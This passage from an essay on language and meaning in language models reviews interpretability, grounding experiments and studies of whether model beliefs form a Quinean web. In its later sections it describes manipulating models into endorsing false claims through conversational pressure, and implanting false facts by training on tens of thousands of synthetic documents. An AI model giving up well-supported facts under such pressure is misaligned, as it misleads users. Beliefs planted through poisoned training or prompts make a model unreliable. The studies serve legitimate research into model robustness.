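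The features don't look much like basic meanings either. When an autoencoder processed "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four features were noticeably active, and the strongest by far was for the word "grow". A random sample from a larger set included features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. One early autoencoder had 4,096 features and a later one had 34 million, many more than there are words. The extra features are often odd. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it may replace separate features for *red*, *blue*, *green*, *circle* and *square* with six for combinations such as *red circle* and *blue square*. If it has a feature for "Lily", it may also learn one for women's names other than "Lily". Grindrod concludes that features are more like additional words. They too lie closer together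 when they are similar in meaning, so a holist can add them to the network.

These objections depend on autoencoders, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that autoencoders are unnecessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved the neuron to another layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence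 for superposition.

How far this holds is still disputed. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In one family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

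If Shone and Dunlap are right, the feature composition view is stronger than Grindrod's paper suggests, because neurons are part of the model, whereas the number of autoencoder features depends on the size of the autoencoder someone chooses to train. But one of their examples shows that a neuron's contribution need not be a unit of meaning. In a small Llama model, a single neuron adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, which have only the name in common. Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as a holist would expect, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So a model can have parts that we can interpret without its words having meanings individually.

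The computer scientist John Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more difficult problem for building meanings by adding features together. Hewitt trained vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. In some pairs, each vector steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer towards four different tasks, depending on its length. Hewitt trained the vectors to produce these effects, so they may not resemble the ones a model normally uses. Even so, we can't rely on adding the features *royal* and *male* to represent something both royal and male.

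### Meaning as a role

Grindrod leaves open whether relations among words are enough for meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that these relations supply a large part of it. They adopt conceptual role theory, which is related to the view that a word's meaning is its role in inference. For example, "force equals mass times acceleration" connects its three terms without quite defining any of them. Most people who understand the equation could say little about what mass ultimately is.

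Piantadosi and Hill wrote partly in answer to Bender and Koller's octopus, which knows how people use the word "coconut" but could not recognize one. They agree that the octopus lacks something, but deny that reference is what gives words their meaning. "Justice" has no object we could point to, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there are none. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but nobody could list them in advance. A country might issue stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see. People would still pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. So the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when people invented credit cards, we knew at once that we could buy stamps with them.

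It follows that to tell whether a model's words have meaning, we have to look at how its internal states relate to one another, not at whether it learned from text or how its designers built it. Piantadosi and Hill think text can produce the right relations because human concepts produced the text. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never received data about zinc ions, but it often leaves a gap exactly where one belongs and puts the surrounding parts of the protein in the right places. Unlike Quine, Piantadosi and Hill include reference in their account, as an optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some words than for others.

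Experiments with invented languages support the claim that models can handle roles, not only familiar sequences of words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described unusual languages to five models without giving examples. In one test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When it asked for an ordinary story, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When it called them the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57%. The same pairs had a different effect because the prompt gave them a different role.

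In a harder test, the models had to translate between two invented languages that used the same verb endings for different tenses. The ending "-qw" marked the past in one language and the future in the other, "-jx" the present and the past, and "-kz" the future and the present. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models did better than random strings, and one sometimes matched the answer key exactly. But when the answers had to consist mostly of numerals and punctuation, with no symbols from the prompt, four of the five models scored close to zero on the main measure. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so their failures are weaker evidence than their successes. Because the descriptions were in English, the experiment shows that models can transfer relations from old words to new ones, but it does not test whether the old words are connected with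 anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that playing the right role is still not enough for a word to have meaning. They consider the word "and", the case that suits Piantadosi and Hill best. According to many conceptual role theorists, anyone who infers "p and q" from "p" together with "q", and infers "p" and "q" from "p and q", means *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant this theory, and also grant that a model's inputs and outputs follow both rules. They still deny that its "and" means anything, because the theory concerns the part a concept plays in somebody's reasoning or actions. If a model has no concepts, its outputs fit the pattern without anyone having reasoned. The dispute is then about what reasoning is. Piantadosi and Hill think a model's structured internal states, which cause its outputs, distinguish it from a parrot.

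### Swapping red and yellow

Piantadosi and Hill also make a stronger claim, that having the right relationships lets us determine reference. We can check this in a small case. Suppose a text-only model gives "red" and "orange" a similarity of 0.9, "orange" and "yellow" 0.9, and "red" and "yellow" 0.2. We also have a red, an orange and a yellow card, and people who have never heard the words rate how alike the colours look. Their ratings are the same three numbers. Can we match the words to the cards using only the numbers?

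There are six ways to match the three words to the three cards. For each, the table gives the similarity ratings of the cards we would call "red" and "orange", then "orange" and "yellow", then "red" and "yellow". The last column repeats this for a second case, in which the similarity of orange and yellow is 0.6 for both the words and the cards.

| "Red" | "Orange" | "Yellow" | First case (needs 0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Second case (needs 0.9, 0.6, 0.2) |
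|---|---|---|---|---|
| red card | orange card | yellow card | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2: fits | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2: fits |
| yellow card | orange card | red card | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2: fits | 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 |
| orange card | red card | yellow card | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 |
| red card | yellow card | orange card | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |
| orange card | yellow card | red card | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 |
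| yellow card | red card | orange card | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 |

In the first case, two matches fit equally well, because swapping red and yellow leaves every similarity unchanged. In the second, only the correct match fits, because the pattern of similarities is lopsided. A real vocabulary has thousands of words and a very irregular pattern of similarities, so there may be only one good way to match it to the world.

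But in both cases we relied on people who looked at the cards. Without their ratings, we would know only that the cards stand in *some* relation with the same pattern as the words, which is hardly worth knowing. The mathematician Max Newman pointed this out in 1928 in reply to Russell's argument in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world.

In the last row of the table, "red" means the yellow card, "orange" the red one and "yellow" the orange one. We can invent a relation between cards that scores 0.9 for yellow and red, 0.6 for red and orange, and 0.2 for yellow and orange. It has nothing to do with how the cards look, but it is a relation in the mathematical sense because it assigns a number to each pair. With this relation, the wrong match fits perfectly, and we can invent another relation for any other match. So the claim that the cards have the structure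 of the words is true of any three things, and all we learn from it is that there are at least three of them. Russell admitted that Newman was right.

Quine's proxy functions depend on the same kind of freedom, since they too reinterpret the relations along with the objects. David Lewis resisted a similar argument by Putnam by saying that only some relations count. He thought that the world itself makes some relations more natural than others, and that our words refer to the natural ones unless something prevents it. Looking alike would presumably be more natural than the relation we just invented. Someone who agrees with Lewis can think that text alone comes close to fixing reference, but a follower of Quine will ask what evidence could show which relations are natural.

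The objection does not undermine the weaker claim that a model's words have conceptual roles, since a role needs no match with anything outside the model. It shows that roles do not fix reference unless something else supplies the relations between things. For people, the senses supply them. A text-only model has descriptions of what looks like what, but "looks like" is one more expression that needs an interpretation.

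### Colours, feet and photographs

Experimenters can supply the missing relations themselves, as Abdou and colleagues did for colour in 2021. They compared the arrangement of colour words inside models trained on text with a standard map of colours, in which distances reflect how different the colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Piantadosi and Hill also report a 2021 finding that language models needed only a few examples connecting words with colours to match the rest.

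The 2021 result shows that text carries information about how colours look, but the researchers supplied the map of colours. Quigley and Maynard's *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (2026) proposes that if an examiner supplies the translation from a system's internal states into meanings, the translation is part of the test, not of the system. By this rule, the colour experiment supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim about roles but leaves open what the model's word "red" refers to.

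A later study by Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) covers more of the vocabulary, comparing how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. Some ratings had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how much we use our feet to deal with a thing. Models agreed with people most on the first kind, less on the senses and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. Results about people point in a similar direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that people born blind learn from language what animals look like and agree with sighted people about most of it, but do worst on colour.

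Relations among words seem to reproduce some parts of human concepts much better than others. This need not reflect a limit in principle, since people may simply write less about which muscles they use than about what they enjoy. Either way, no single answer about how much these relations can fix will hold for the whole vocabulary.

In the same year, Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried the experiment with the cards on real models, in *It's a (Blind) Match!* They took vectors for images from one model and vectors for words from another. Without telling the program which image went with which word, they looked for the pairing under which the similarities among the images best agreed with the similarities among the words. Even ten images and ten words can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. For many sets, the best pairing was largely correct, and they used the method to build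 a classifier that labelled images without having seen a labelled one.

This is good evidence that the pattern of similarities in language is lopsided enough to be matched to the pattern in pictures. It also fits the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's suggestion, which Xie and Alanwar describe, that reference is probably learnable from text because patterns of word use are stable across languages and kinds of input. Because the photographs come with similarities of their own, Newman's objection does not apply here, but the experiment also doesn't show that a model could find the match from text alone.

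### When the deciding scene never occurs

A learner that can see the things people are talking about may still see the wrong ones. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) checks this in a world small enough for an exact test, with 32 scenes that differ in shape (triangle or circle), colour (red or blue), motion (fast or still) and number (one to four). A computer program had to work out the vocabulary of an invented language by showing scenes to a speaker and recording the speaker's words. In the main experiments the speaker was a simple program that followed the rules perfectly, and a language model in that role gave identical results.

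The word "zumu" meant *red and fast*, but the researchers deliberately restricted the program to the 24 scenes in which the red and fast things were exactly the red triangles. A learner that used only the statistics of these scenes chose *red triangle* in all 50 runs. This was not a reasoning error, since both meanings fitted every scene it had been given.

A more cautious program could construct its own scenes. It looked for scenes on which the remaining hypotheses disagreed, recorded a prediction and then asked the speaker. It got the word right in 28 of 50 runs and left it undecided in the other 22. When the researchers removed the scenes that could decide between the hypotheses, it reported in 9 runs that the word meant either *red and fast* or *red triangle*. It gave no answer in the other 41, so it never settled on a wrong meaning in either test.

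This is a mild version of the problem Quine raised with "gavagai". The program started with the assumption that a word picks out one or two features from a list, which left 32 possible meanings, none of them like "undetached rabbit part". The researchers accept that they have tested only a limited form of Quine's indeterminacy. Within that form, the experiment shows that active questions help more than additional examples of the same kind, and that a careful learner should report both meanings if no possible scene would decide between them. A model in training receives whatever texts people happened to write and cannot ask the writers about a still red triangle.

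### What a perfect learner could not recover

Experiments with existing models can't show what a better model would achieve, so some researchers have looked for proofs that apply to any learner. In 2021, Merrill and colleagues considered texts that contain assertions, which tell a learner whether two expressions have the same value. In simple arithmetic, "2 + 3" has the same value wherever it occurs, so from enough assertions such as "2 + 3 = 5", a learner can work out which expressions are interchangeable and behave as if it knew what they stand for. But the value of "x + 1" depends on what x is there, much as "she" depends on who is under discussion. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages with such expressions, no learner can always work out which expressions have the same value, even with unlimited data.

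The proof covers only some possible languages, which need not include English. It also requires the learner to be right about every pair of expressions, which no human speaker is. The positive result, for languages like arithmetic, shows only that the learner will get the relations between expressions right. By Newman's argument, getting them right would not connect "5" with the number five.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask instead how often a listener who has only the words can recover what a speaker meant. In their model, a speaker in some context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U, and the listener would normally share the context. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning when we know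 only the utterance, written H(M|U), has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the context, and in ordinary conversation it is usually small. The second is the amount that only the context can clear up. If there is a finite number |M| of possible meanings, and p is the probability that the listener gets the meaning right, then

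p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) ÷ log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right. No way of representing the utterance can beat this, however much text went into learning it.

Suppose there are four meanings, and an utterance rules out two of them but leaves the other two equally likely. Then H(M|U) is one bit, and the highest value of p that satisfies the formula is about 0.81. But the listener has to guess between the two remaining meanings, so p can't actually exceed 0.5. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on p, and the real limit may be well below it.

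One of their tests used about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, as in "Have chewing gum?", and about 20% of the lines omitted one. The researchers trained a small network to predict the intended pronoun from a language model's internal activity. The theoretical ceiling was about 0.93. A simple rule that reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and neither the text-only models nor the models trained on images did much better. In another test, people described one of three coloured squares to a partner. The formula for approximate answers gave a ceiling of 0.70, and every model scored below it.

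The models trained on images did no better because nobody showed them the television scene. This indicates that the theorem limits how well people and models alike can interpret a single utterance without its context. A Chinese speaker who saw only the subtitle would also have to guess who was meant. The theorem does not rule out that a model trained on text can learn what the word for "you" means, since a person can know that and still not know whom a stranger is talking to.

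Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and their theorem applies to systems that lack that context. A language model in use usually has the conversation so far, and often much more, so it can recover some of what the utterance alone leaves open. The speaker and listener in Cheng and Cotterell's model also share the same context and exchange only one message. In a real conversation, someone who was unsure who should have the chewing gum would ask.

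## Whether a language model's beliefs form a web

Correcting a wrong number in a telephone directory doesn't affect any other entry. If a language model stored its claims about the world this way, experience could still bear on them, but each unexpected result would count against only one claim. Sentences can be tested against experience together, as Quine thought ours are, only if they are connected so that changing one leads to changes in others.

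In this section, a model believes a claim if it has a stable disposition to assert the claim and reason from it. Researchers dispute whether "belief" is the right word, partly because a model trained on many people's writing may express different people's views in different contexts without having any of its own.

If a model's beliefs form a web, a change in one should spread to those that depend on it. Beliefs that support many others should be harder to change, and the model's confidence should respond to evidence. Researchers have tested for these properties by changing models' weights and by adding text to the context.

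### Editing one fact

Some editing methods change a single fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights. An edit might change a model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" from "Paris Saint-Germain" to "Inter Miami". The country Messi lives in should then change too, but his date of birth should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) compiled 4,000 edits, each with about two dozen questions about related facts. The results included only cases in which the edit had worked and the model had answered the related questions correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy on the related questions was only 38 to 66% for models ranging from GPT-2 to LLaMA.

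In samples of failures, at least two thirds of the wrong answers were new mistakes or replies such as "unknown", rather than the old answers. So the edits did affect related facts, unlike changing an entry in a telephone directory, but often in the wrong way. Accuracy on logical consequences was lowest for edits about popular subjects, which have many related facts. With one model and method, it was 5.5% for these subjects and 53.8% for randomly chosen ones.

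Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average this way than with a standard editing method. This suggests that the model could infer many of the consequences, and that the failures came from the editing method. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that there is little reason to expect a few steps of training on one answer to trigger whatever process a model might have for revising its beliefs. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model's beliefs are unconnected.

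Hase and colleagues add that when one belief is edited, it is often unclear what else should change. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, we could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. The right conclusion depends on our other beliefs, as a holist would expect, so no list of consequences can be correct for every model. To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on artificial sentences about people and places, in which people who had studied at a certain architecture school were likely, but not certain, to be architects. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each claim should be after an edit. The edited models' probabilities consistently diverged from the calculated ones.

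In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tested popular editing methods and still found gaps of up to 24% between performance on the edited facts and on what follows from them.

### Implanting a fact with documents

Changes spread much better when researchers train a model on thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 such documents, including articles and textbook passages. The researchers compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to selected weights.

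They then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment budget. They also challenged the models, for example by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

| Method | What it changes | Does the claim affect related answers? | Does it survive challenges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | context | usually | often not |
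| Direct edits | weights | mostly not | mostly not |
| Training on documents | weights | usually | usually, unless it contradicts basic knowledge |

The results for prompts explain why "Imagine that" worked so well for Cohen and colleagues. A model can reason consistently from a supposition without believing it, so testing only the consequences it draws does not show what it believes.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, even its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars changed. But the researchers had deliberately written many consequences of each claim into the documents. When they instead used the same number of paraphrases of one description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect tasks. A person who learns a surprising fact can usually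 work out some of its consequences without reading thousands of articles that assume it. The experiment shows that a model's claims can be connected, but part of the connection came from the training texts.

### Looking for a centre

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models have a centre like the one in Quine's web, using 1,709 sets of sentences based on scientific facts. One set states that young amphibians live in water, then adds that someone reports seeing one on land. The models had to choose the better explanation, either that young amphibians do not live in water or that something unusual, such as a shortage of food, had driven this one ashore. GPT-4 chose the explanation that kept the general fact in 79.5% of cases.

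Kim and Thorne then presented the general fact alongside a statement that nothing unusual had happened, and asked which of the two should be revised. GPT-4 now protected the general fact in only 15.6% of cases. When told that someone had observed a kidney outside the abdomen, for example, it chose to revise "Kidney is located in the abdomen" and keep the claim that nobody had made a mistake. Of five people who answered these questions, three protected the general fact more than half the time, and the other two did so more often than the models.

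It is hard to say what GPT-4 was disposed to give up if a change of wording could reverse its choice. The results are also weak evidence about whether its beliefs have a centre, because many of these facts are not central in Quine's sense. One of the generalizations was that sharks live in oceans, and a single reliable sighting of a shark in a lake is a good reason to qualify it. GPT-4 may have treated the second task as a logic exercise and taken the observation as given.

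Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five claims that seem more secure: that the earth is round, that the moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that two and two make four, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment.

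The researchers got every model to give in, the older ones usually within three to eight turns. In the conversations about Spain, they got models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner to agree that they were the user's friends and that friends trust each other. The models then accepted that Barcelona is the capital. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, often rejected this kind of pressure and pointed out what was wrong with the premises. They gave in after the researchers argued that a system trained on data cannot check its own reasoning and so has no right to be sure of anything.

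Under Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation, the models should have dropped their agreement to trust the friend about everything instead of moving Spain's capital. A model can drop that agreement with little change to its other beliefs, whereas moving the capital conflicts with maps, textbooks and news reports. But Quine was describing how people respond to unexpected experiences, and nobody in these conversations offered any evidence about Spain. The models may also have been playing along. After GPT-4o agreed that the earth is flat, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as a lamp circling overhead, which is consistent with telling a story.

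Sokol and colleagues are careful not to overstate their results. They counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs, so they report no rates. They did not test people with the same conversations. They also say that conversations cannot reveal how a model's claims are organized inside it, and that Madrid is "the most peripheral of the five". Since they did not try to talk the models out of trivial claims, we cannot tell whether the important ones had extra protection, but they found that any such protection can fail.

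These conversations also left the weights unchanged, so a model that accepted Barcelona in one conversation would still reject it at the start of the next. If a model has a lasting web of belief, trying to change its weights should reveal which claims it holds most firmly.

Slocum and colleagues found roughly this when they sorted their false claims by how obviously wrong they were. The most plausible were about recent events. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour. The least plausible, such as the false law of gravity, contradicted basic knowledge. Training implanted the plausible claims firmly, and the models defended them in debate. The implausible claims took more training documents to implant, and the models held them less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text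 that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues could also predict how well a claim would take hold from the probability the original model assigned to it. On most of their measures, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

This is the closest match so far to Quine's centre and edge, but as Sokol and colleagues note, how probable a claim is differs from how central it is. Someone may be certain of a claim on which nothing else depends, such as what they had for breakfast. To separate the two, researchers would have to implant denials of claims that a model is equally sure of, some of which support many other claims and some very few. Kim and Thorne tried something similar and found that GPT-2 learned to deny general scientific facts as easily as other facts, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

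### Responding to evidence

A web of beliefs also has to respond to evidence in the right places. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of passages and asked how confident the models were in their answers. The figures below are for GPT-3.5-turbo on science questions.

| Passage | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
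| none | 0.85 | 67% |
| supports the right answer | 0.94 | 84% |
| conflicts with the right answer | 0.83 | 57% |
| belongs to another question | 0.71 | 53% |

Supporting passages raised the models' confidence, as Bayesians would expect. Conflicting passages lowered confidence in most tests, but the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily mean the other models responded unreasonably, because the figures measure a model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. A model that switches to the answer in a misleading passage may reasonably be as confident in it as it was in its first answer.

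The irrelevant passages are harder to reconcile with a web of beliefs. They should have made no difference, yet they lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence more than the conflicting ones did. Passages from a different field, such as mathematics problems added to science questions, had less effect. So the models' answers were sensitive to text that had no bearing on them, especially if it was on a similar subject. A holist can allow that any statement might in principle bear on any other, but only through further beliefs that connect them, and there is no sign of such beliefs here.

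These models are fairly old, and the evidence consisted of passages written for the test. The experiment shows how models weigh what they are told, but in Quine's account beliefs are revised in response to observations. In a closer test, a model would make a prediction and run a program whose output contradicted it, and researchers would then check which of its other claims had changed.

### When a claim in the prompt becomes a belief

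*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment that makes the distinction between the context and the weights less clear. The model Qwen3-8B seldom adopted a false claim from its prompt, and when it went along with one, it nearly always mentioned where the claim came from. Mentioning the source does not by itself show disbelief, since people often name the newspaper in which they read something they believe. But Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false claim.

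They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in the prompt before the documents that assumed it. After training, they put new false claims in the prompt. The share of answers in which the model relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared. The model was still easier to talk out of these claims than a model trained on documents about a single claim.

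Whether a model treats a statement in its context as a supposition or a fact depends partly on its training. This matters for a system that learns about the world mainly through its context, such as by reading the output of its tools. A result may never affect the system's other claims if the system treats it as merely something it was told. But if the system treats everything in the prompt as fact, anyone who can write in the prompt can change what it believes.

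Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some places they had made up. Models that had a single false claim implanted in their weights, through training on documents about it, became worse at telling the difference. The model trained on many claims in the prompt kept most of its ability. Under the principle of minimum mutilation, the change in the first group spread further than it should have. A person who learned something surprising about Jupiter might have to revise many beliefs, but not their views about Hogwarts.
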